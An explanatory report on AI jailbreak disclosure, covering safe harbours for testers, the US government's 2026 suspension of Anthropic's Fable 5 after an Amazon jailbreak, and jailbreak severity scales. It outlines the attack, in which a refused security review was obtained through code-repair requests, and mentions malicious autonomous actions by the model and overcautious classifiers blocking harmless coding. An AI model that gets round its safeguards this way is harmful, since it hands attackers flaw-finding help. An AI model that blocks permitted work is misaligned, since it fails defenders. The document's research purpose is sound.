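### Saying that a flaw exists

Willis (2025) announced a trial in which Project Zero would tell the public about a new flaw within roughly a week of reporting it. The notice named the maker, the product, and the dates of the report and the deadline, but left out the technical details.

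Something similar could work for jailbreaks. A notice could identify the model and the kind of request, and give a date for publishing more details. This would put some public pressure on the company straight away without giving copiers a prompt to paste. It would also establish who found the method first, which matters to people whose reputations depend on it.

But readers of a notice have to take the finder's word. Project Zero can rely on that trust because it has published thorough reports for years and people can compare its notices with the details that follow. An unknown jailbreaker has no such record, and a notice with no date attached may never be followed by evidence. Companies might also object that revealing even the category of request shows rival jailbreakers where to try, though they already know that the most heavily guarded subjects attract the largest rewards.

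### What testers risk

Jailbreakers who want to report a flaw privately may have to admit that they broke the company's rules to find it. Longpre and colleagues looked at seven companies in 2024 and found that the terms of service for leading systems, including those of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, prohibited bypassing safeguards. A company could close the tester's account, often without giving a reason, or sue.

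Longpre and colleagues described OpenAI's enforcement as often lax, but they knew of researchers who had lost accounts at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney. Midjourney, which makes an image generator, suspended researchers most often. It repeatedly suspended an artist who was showing that its system reproduced copyrighted images, and he lost hundreds of dollars in subscriptions. The paper leaves out the details of most other cases to protect the researchers involved, so outsiders can't judge whether those suspensions were fair.

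The researchers also described subtler effects that they and their colleagues had experienced. Some people waited to see what happened to others before starting, and some chose milder subjects because they feared the reaction to serious ones. The researchers acknowledge that this informal sample, drawn from people who had gone ahead with their research, omits anyone the rules had put off altogether.

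Jailbreakers also face some legal uncertainty in the United States. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets companies sue people who access a computer without authorisation or exceed their authorisation. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act prohibits getting round technical locks on copyrighted works. It isn't obvious that typing a persuasive sentence into a chatbot breaks either law. But when The New York Times sued OpenAI over copyright, OpenAI argued that the newspaper's own testing of its model amounted to hacking.

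### The safe-harbour proposal

Longpre and colleagues proposed a two-part safe harbour, a promise not to punish people who test a system in good faith. The legal part would commit a company not to sue these testers under either of those laws or for breaking its terms of service. The technical part would protect their accounts, because testers who are locked out can't continue their work even if they are safe from lawsuits.

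In return, testers would have to report flaws promptly, respect other people's privacy, avoid damaging the system, and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. Pliny's GPT-4o prompt, published on the model's launch day, would not have met these conditions.

Under the proposal, a claim of good faith would depend on what the person had done, and someone who had never reported anything would find it hard to prove. This addresses a fear companies might have, that anyone caught misusing a chatbot would claim to be a researcher. Longpre and colleagues also insisted that the company should not be the only judge of good faith. At the time, Anthropic and Meta reserved that decision for themselves in their promises to security researchers.

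For the technical part, the paper suggested letting universities or non-profit organisations approve researchers and take responsibility for them. A company unwilling to delegate approval could offer a proper appeal against suspensions. The first option would suit academics better than most jailbreakers. A pseudonymous student with no supervisor would still depend on the appeal, and might have to reveal their identity to make one.

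OpenAI responded to an early draft by extending its own safe harbour to academic research on model safety, though Longpre and colleagues thought the scope was still unclear. In 2025 Longpre and others published another paper on the subject, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*.

A company's promise can't protect anyone from criminal charges. The US Department of Justice said in 2022 that prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research, but it defined such research as work on security flaws. Longpre and colleagues wanted the definition to include work on any behaviour that a company's usage policy forbids, which would cover jailbreaks more clearly. Some tests would still be risky, because producing certain images is illegal in some places whatever the tester's purpose.

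Researchers had also asked for a DMCA exemption to investigate bias in generative AI, but the US Copyright Office recommended against it in October 2024. Even with an exemption, a company could still have closed their accounts, so the decision probably mattered less in practice than the terms of service.

### What testers can rely on in 2026

AI companies now let selected people attempt things that their general terms prohibit. The biology bounties do this for approved applicants, who must agree to secrecy. OpenAI's Daybreak programme, which the company said had "thousands" of participants, gives security professionals access to strong models. Justicz told Fernholz that he got in by uploading a photo of his driving licence. But Daybreak is for finding flaws in other software, so membership doesn't include permission to jailbreak the model.

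Outside such programmes, the position is still unclear. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* covers technical vulnerabilities in the company's websites, applications and other internet-facing systems. X's terms have prohibited jailbreaking since January, so someone testing its chatbot Grok could lose the account they would use to announce the result.

The contrast with software is sharpest at Anthropic. Its *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* sets the 30- and 45-day targets for flaws that the company finds in other people's products, and does not generally apply to flaws that outsiders report to Anthropic. A volunteer who maintains free software may therefore have 30 days before Anthropic publishes a serious flaw in it, while someone who reports a biological jailbreak through Anthropic's bounty has no date after which they may publish it.

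It is reasonable to treat a biological jailbreak more cautiously, because a reworded version might still work after the fix. But that risk doesn't justify having no date for publishing even a summary without the prompt. A summary would let outsiders learn how the safeguards had failed and how long the company had taken to respond.

### The method Pliny kept back

On 24 July 2026 Pliny said that he had a method that worked on all the leading models, but that he would not publish it because he feared "more model bans". Readers therefore could not test his claim.

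He had reason for this fear. In June the US government had restricted Fable 5 after learning of a jailbreak, and the model had been available again for little more than three weeks. AI Safety Newsletter's *AISN #76* reports that the government had also restricted access to OpenAI's GPT-5.6. People who report ordinary software flaws had noticed too. In June *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on security research policy, wrote that "the disclosure community is downstream of all of it".

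Pliny kept the flaw secret because he worried that the authorities would take models away from their users, whereas a software researcher usually waits so that the maker can protect users before attackers learn the details. His worry fits his long-standing view that guardrails do little good and that people should have more access to AI, so he need not have changed his mind about whether jailbreaks are dangerous. An anonymous critic had earlier complained that Pliny's sensational announcements might bring strict rules, and in July Pliny was acting on much the same concern.

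The announcement still made public that every leading model shared a weakness, the detail most likely to worry an official. Saying nothing would have been safer if he wanted to avoid a ban. A private report to the companies might have got the weakness fixed, but he has said that companies never fully patch his jailbreaks, and the report could also have reached the government, as the one about Fable 5 did.

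No independent test appears to have confirmed or disproved the claim since. One approach could plausibly work on many models, because the Italian researchers' poetry did. But "worked" could mean anything from producing rude song lyrics to giving detailed help with a cyber attack. Pliny's announcement about Fable 5 the month before had also turned out to be open to serious dispute.

If he was right, keeping the method secret would protect the models from a ban only until somebody else found it. That person might post it within the hour, sell it, or use it without telling anyone.

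## What happened when a jailbreak led a government to act?

On Friday 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department restricted two of Anthropic's models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, after officials learned of a jailbreak. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, describes the order as the first known use of American export controls against a specific advanced AI model. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

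### From launch to shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards, on Tuesday 9 June. Fable 5, the public version, had the strictest classifiers Anthropic had ever used. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of organisations in its Project Glasswing, which use it to find flaws in software they want to defend. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), a source close to Anthropic said that it had told the government about the launch several times and that the government had not objected.

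Relations between Anthropic and the Trump administration were already poor. Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, describe an earlier dispute in which Anthropic wanted its Pentagon contract to rule out autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The administration told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models and labelled the company a supply chain risk. Security officials were also uneasy about who had access to Mythos. Anthropic had given the government a list of 111 organisations that would get it, then added about 50 more. One was reportedly a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of having ties to China. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

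Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, then found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026) reports that Amazon told Anthropic first. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a scheduled call about something else. They encouraged him to tell the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, which he did that day. Herrera and Nolan got this account from two people familiar with Amazon. Axios reports instead that Amazon called officials on Thursday night specifically to share the report, and that at least five other companies, which it did not name, had also called by Friday morning.

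The two sides disagree about how much warning Anthropic received. An official, speaking anonymously, told Axios that the administration spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade the company to withdraw Fable 5. An anonymous source at Anthropic said the company got a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", with no further details.

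Anthropic received the order at 5:21 p.m. Washington time, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, required the company to get approval before offering either model to anyone abroad or to any foreign national in the United States. US export rules can treat giving technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, so the order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it suspended both models for all users. Its other models stayed available.

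Willison (2026) recorded when Fable 5 went offline in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. He had written a script that sent the model a greeting about once a minute. The model answered at 9:58 p.m. Washington time, and the next attempt returned an error.

### Which jailbreak?

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company's fullest account of the episode, names only a report from Amazon as the trigger for the government's action. CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat* attributes the administration's alarm to reports from Amazon and "another cybersecurity researcher". That researcher may well have been Pliny the Liberator, who had announced his own Fable 5 jailbreak on X that week.

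CNAS quotes administration officials as attributing the jailbreak to a "highly credible trusted partner", a description that fits Amazon much better than an anonymous jailbreaker. Officials may also have seen Pliny's posts, but none of the officials quoted in these accounts mentioned them.

The UK AI Security Institute had also partly jailbroken Fable 5 in its early testing. Xander Davies, who leads its red team, wrote on X on launch day that the model had given malicious answers and had sometimes carried out several malicious steps by itself. The technology news site The Stack reported that he called this "substantial progress towards a universal jailbreak" and that it was unclear whether his result had influenced the order. His result sounds more serious than what Amazon found.

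### What Amazon's researchers did

Most of what the public knows about the Amazon report comes from Anthropic and Katie Moussouris, founder of the security company Luta Security, who received a copy from Anthropic. She wrote in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that she appeared to be the only outside expert who had read it.

The researchers collected open-source code with publicly known flaws and wrote new code with deliberate flaws. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but agreed to repair it. The researchers then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts that tested the repairs. Kahn (2026) explains in *‘Fix this code’* that this could help an attacker because a model must find a flaw before it can repair it, so the repairs reveal where the flaws are.

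Anthropic's two accounts of the report differ slightly. On 12 June the company said it had seen the technique identify a few minor, known flaws. On 30 June it added that in one case Fable 5 had written code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw. This is less comfortable for Anthropic, which tries to stop Fable 5 from writing exploits automatically. The code may be the output that Moussouris considered ordinary testing, since one way to check a repair is to try the attack it is supposed to stop.

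### Serious or routine?

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science and technology advisers, put the administration's case on X the day after the order. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) reports him saying that officials had asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. He said the administration then issued the order "reluctantly" and wanted to lift it once Anthropic had fixed the problem.

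Another official told Politico, in a passage reproduced by the privacy professionals' association IAPP, that export controls were "a last resort" after hours of begging Anthropic to cooperate. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the jailbreak or pause access, and accused the company of a "lack of seriousness".

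Sacks also accused Anthropic of inconsistency. The company had warned that Mythos was too dangerous for general release, and he argued that a way past the guardrails on such a model could hardly be trivial. His argument would be strong if the jailbreak had given access to the abilities that made Mythos dangerous, such as finding several flaws and combining them into a complete attack, but Anthropic said it had not.

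To support this, the company gave the tasks in the Amazon report to other models. Several less capable ones, including its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. Every model it tested, even the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration of an exploit. Anthropic argued that if every company had to recall a product over one narrow jailbreak, nearly all new releases would stop. In response, an official told Axios that other companies' models were not a national security threat because none of them surpassed the bar Mythos had set.

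Officials were therefore worried about what the model could do if its safeguards failed, while Anthropic was describing what this particular failure had let through. Either could be the right focus. A minor failure may mean a worse one is possible, but every model has minor failures, so they are little help in deciding which model to withdraw.

Only Anthropic has reported how other models performed on the report's exact tasks. Outsiders can use most of those models but can't repeat the comparison without the report.

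### What outsiders thought

Moussouris agreed with Anthropic. She thought the researchers had seen a model help with the everyday defensive work of finding a flaw, fixing it and testing the fix. She has helped write international standards for disclosing software flaws and sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee. She told The Atlantic that Anthropic was not paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026). However, Anthropic chose her as a reviewer, and she campaigned against the order.

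Kahn reports that an unnamed source told Axios the administration considered her a "radical Democrat" and that sending her the report might have inflamed the dispute. Neither claim affects whether she was right about the code.

About 100 security professionals signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, organised it, and the signatories included employees of Nvidia, Google and Adobe. They wrote that Mythos-class models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but not uniquely so. Moussouris acknowledged that her colleagues had not read the Amazon report. The letter is good evidence that many professionals regard this sort of help as normal, but weaker evidence about what Amazon's researchers found.

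Critics also objected to the way the government had acted. Charlie Bullock of LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the order was on "very shaky legal ground", because Lutnick had relied on powers that lawmakers never designed for publicly available AI systems. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, told CyberScoop that restrictions on advanced models might sometimes be justified, but only through a transparent process with consistent rules. Anthropic took a similar position. The think tank Brookings complained that denying foreigners the best American models undermined the administration's own plan to sell American AI to allies.

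The jailbreak may not have been the government's only reason. Fortune (2026) lists reported concerns about unauthorised Chinese access alongside Amazon's warning. Semafor's source said the White House suspected a group linked to China had got into Mythos. Anthropic replied that the White House had not raised this in their conversations about the jailbreak. Sacks denied any connection with Anthropic's earlier disputes with the administration.

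### How the models came back

Anthropic sent technical staff to Washington that weekend. By Tuesday 16 June the talks had ended without agreement. According to press accounts that Herrera and Nolan cite, officials wanted guardrails that nobody could bypass.

That demand was probably impossible to meet. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026) describes a proof published the same month by Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology. He argued that no finite set of guardrails can stop every possible hostile prompt. The proof doesn't show how hard the remaining gaps are to find.

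By 18 June, Politico reported that the two sides were discussing a joint way to judge how dangerous a jailbreak is. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations. These included more than 100 companies and agencies, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available worldwide the next day.

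Anthropic made several commitments to the government when it announced the models' return:

- For models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, it will give officials early access to both the model and its safeguards, with Anthropic staff to help them run tests.
- It will investigate significant jailbreaks quickly, notify officials and let them test the new safeguards it builds in response.
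- It will set up teams and provide computing power for joint research.
- It will work with the government and other companies on a voluntary security standard for the industry.

A person familiar with the events had told Axios that the order amounted to "a de-facto licensing regime", because companies would not want to cross the White House again. The early access is voluntary, but an administration official had already said that anything as capable as Mythos would need to go through the government first. A serious finding that jailbreakers report privately to Anthropic may now reach officials.

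### The fix and its cost

Anthropic responded with the new classifier, which it says blocks Amazon's technique in over 99 per cent of cases. In the rest, the company says, the model may give information too vague to help an attacker.

Anthropic says that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing body, tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". That judgement is public only in Anthropic's words. Resilient Cyber states that CAISI also independently verified the 99 per cent figure, but Anthropic doesn't claim that.

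The new classifier supplemented safeguards that were already unusually cautious. Anthropic had launched Fable 5 with a wide "safety margin", meaning that it set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless. A minor jailbreak may therefore get an answer that the classifiers should have blocked but that isn't dangerous. Anthropic believes that all the Fable 5 jailbreaks reported by 30 June were of this minor kind, which is hard to reconcile with Davies's description of malicious answers and actions.

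The safety margin also affects people doing harmless work. The open letter's signatories said that Fable 5's protections were so aggressive that security workers were joking about them on launch day. Anthropic admits that the new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, though it gave no figure for the increase. In July, the Resilient Cyber writer asked Fable 5 for recent research on jailbreaks, and the safeguards moved him to Opus 4.8.

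Moussouris had predicted in June that Anthropic could not meaningfully fix the behaviour and that trying would weaken the model for defenders. Anthropic did block the particular technique, if the 99 per cent figure is right, but her second prediction was largely correct. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, she pointed out that most organisations will never qualify for Mythos and so can't avoid the stricter safeguards. She also argued that attackers can use other models. That is true for the help Amazon's researchers obtained, if other models can give it, but less true for anything only Mythos can do.

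### A scale from 0 to 4

The government and Anthropic had no agreed way of deciding how serious the jailbreak was. Anthropic began drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners, and in July it published an early version called the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale. Its five levels run from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. The scale covers only hacking, so it has no rating for a prompt that gets a chatbot to write erotica or instructions for making a biological weapon.

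Anthropic scores a jailbreak on four axes:

| Axis | What it measures | What scores high | What scores low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have | Expert-level output, or a big saving of time for experts | Results that ordinary tools or weaker models can match |
| Breadth | How many different targets or kinds of attack it works on | One technique that works on many | A technique that works on a single flaw |
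| Ease of weaponization | How much effort it takes to get from the technique to a working attack | Success on the first or second try | Skilled prompting and many retries |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | A method that is already public | Months of specialist work, or a secret kept by a trusted reporter |

The scores add up to a provisional level. Assessors can raise this level but not lower it. They can raise it, for instance, if one output is a new and critical flaw in widely used software, or if nobody can fix the jailbreak soon. But if capability gain is zero, the jailbreak is CJS-0 and the other axes aren't scored.

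Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in a widely used piece of logging software that became public in December 2021. If someone had jailbroken a model that month and got it to find Log4Shell when no other tool could, the attacker would have gained something nobody else had, so the capability gain would have been high and the jailbreak serious. A jailbreak that produced the same result today would be CJS-0, because every security scanner already detects Log4Shell and the attacker would gain nothing.

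The same rule would apply to a famous prompt such as DAN. Its text is all over the internet, so it would get the top score for discoverability. If it still worked, users would only have to paste it in, so it would score high on ease of weaponization, and it might also work on many kinds of request. But if it only got the model to describe an attack found in any textbook, its capability gain would be zero and its level would be CJS-0. Adding up the four scores instead would have made it look fairly serious because it was popular and convenient. A prompt nobody had heard of could score much higher if it got a new model to find flaws that no other tool could.

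The jailbreak that took Fable 5 offline would probably also be rated CJS-0, based on Anthropic's evidence that weaker models could do everything in the report. Officials believed it had unlocked dangerous abilities, so they would have scored it high for capability gain. The scale would have shown Anthropic and the officials exactly where they disagreed, but somebody would still have had to test the other models and persuade both sides to accept the result.

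Because the scale compares each jailbreak with existing tools, the measured capability gain from jailbreaking any one model falls as rival models improve, even though attackers can do more than before. The scale therefore doesn't measure how dangerous the available models are as a group.

### The CNAS proposal

CNAS had published its own four axes on 26 June, four days before the government lifted the controls. Three are close to Anthropic's. *Universality* is like breadth but covers every subject instead of only hacking. *Unlocks*, like capability gain, covers how dangerous the content is and whether people could already get it elsewhere. *Diffusion* is how many people can obtain or reproduce the jailbreak, which combines discoverability with part of ease of weaponization.

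The fourth axis, *depth*, has no direct equivalent on Anthropic's scale. It distinguishes a jailbreak that works for one question and answer, one that lasts through a conversation, and one that works while the model carries out a long task by itself. This would have been useful for assessing the UK institute's jailbreak, which became more serious when the testers extended it from single answers to a series of actions. Anthropic's assessors could partly account for depth under capability gain, but it would be less visible.

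The CNAS proposal is mostly about who should assess jailbreaks. CAISI and the National Security Agency would receive reports of jailbreaks, reproduce them and test them on models from several companies before judging their severity. Depending on the result, the response could range from a patch to identity checks for users or, in the worst cases, cutting off public access. The proposal has no numerical scores and no rule that stops the assessment at zero.

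If this process had existed in June, officials could have checked whether weaker models produced the same results before they issued an order. But testing several models takes time, and the administration gave Anthropic only hours. The CNAS proposal would also let the government decide when the public could learn about a jailbreak, and jailbreakers who already distrust company secrecy would be unlikely to welcome that.

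### Reports, critics and adopters

When Anthropic brought Fable 5 back, it launched its HackerOne programme for cyber jailbreaks of the model. It said it was setting up a team to watch the main reporting channels day and night, and promised to begin deploying preliminary protections as soon as it confirmed a jailbreak of the most severe kind. Getting Claude to reveal its system prompt doesn't count, since Anthropic publishes its system prompts.

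A company that invites jailbreak reports needs a way to prioritise them. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* cites research by one of its writers that found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models by combining simple public techniques. If other researchers can do the same, staff who treated every report as an emergency would soon be overwhelmed.

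Resilient Cyber's article supports a common scale but compares this one with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10. For years, organisations used CVSS scores to decide which flaws to fix first, although the scores don't show whether anyone is exploiting a flaw or whether the affected computer is exposed to the internet. The US cyber security agency, CISA, has replaced repair rules based on CVSS with a broader decision process.

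The jailbreak scale could mislead people in the same way. The same technique might work on a shop's customer service chatbot and on an AI agent that can change a company's live systems. It could get the same severity score in both cases, even though the company has far more to lose than the shop.

The article also objects that AI companies would score jailbreaks of their own products. Anthropic has an obvious interest in low scores, especially after an order that took its best models off the market. Its rule against lowering a provisional level only partly addresses this, because the company can still choose a low score for capability gain initially. The article favours scoring by an independent body such as OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security, which is already developing a scoring system for AI flaws. The writer acknowledges that he is a founding member of that project.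 Its other founding members include people from Anthropic, Google and Microsoft.

On 22 November 2026 Anthropic's page still described the CJS scale as an early draft. By December no other AI company, standards body or government appears to have announced adopting the scale, including the partners helping to write it.
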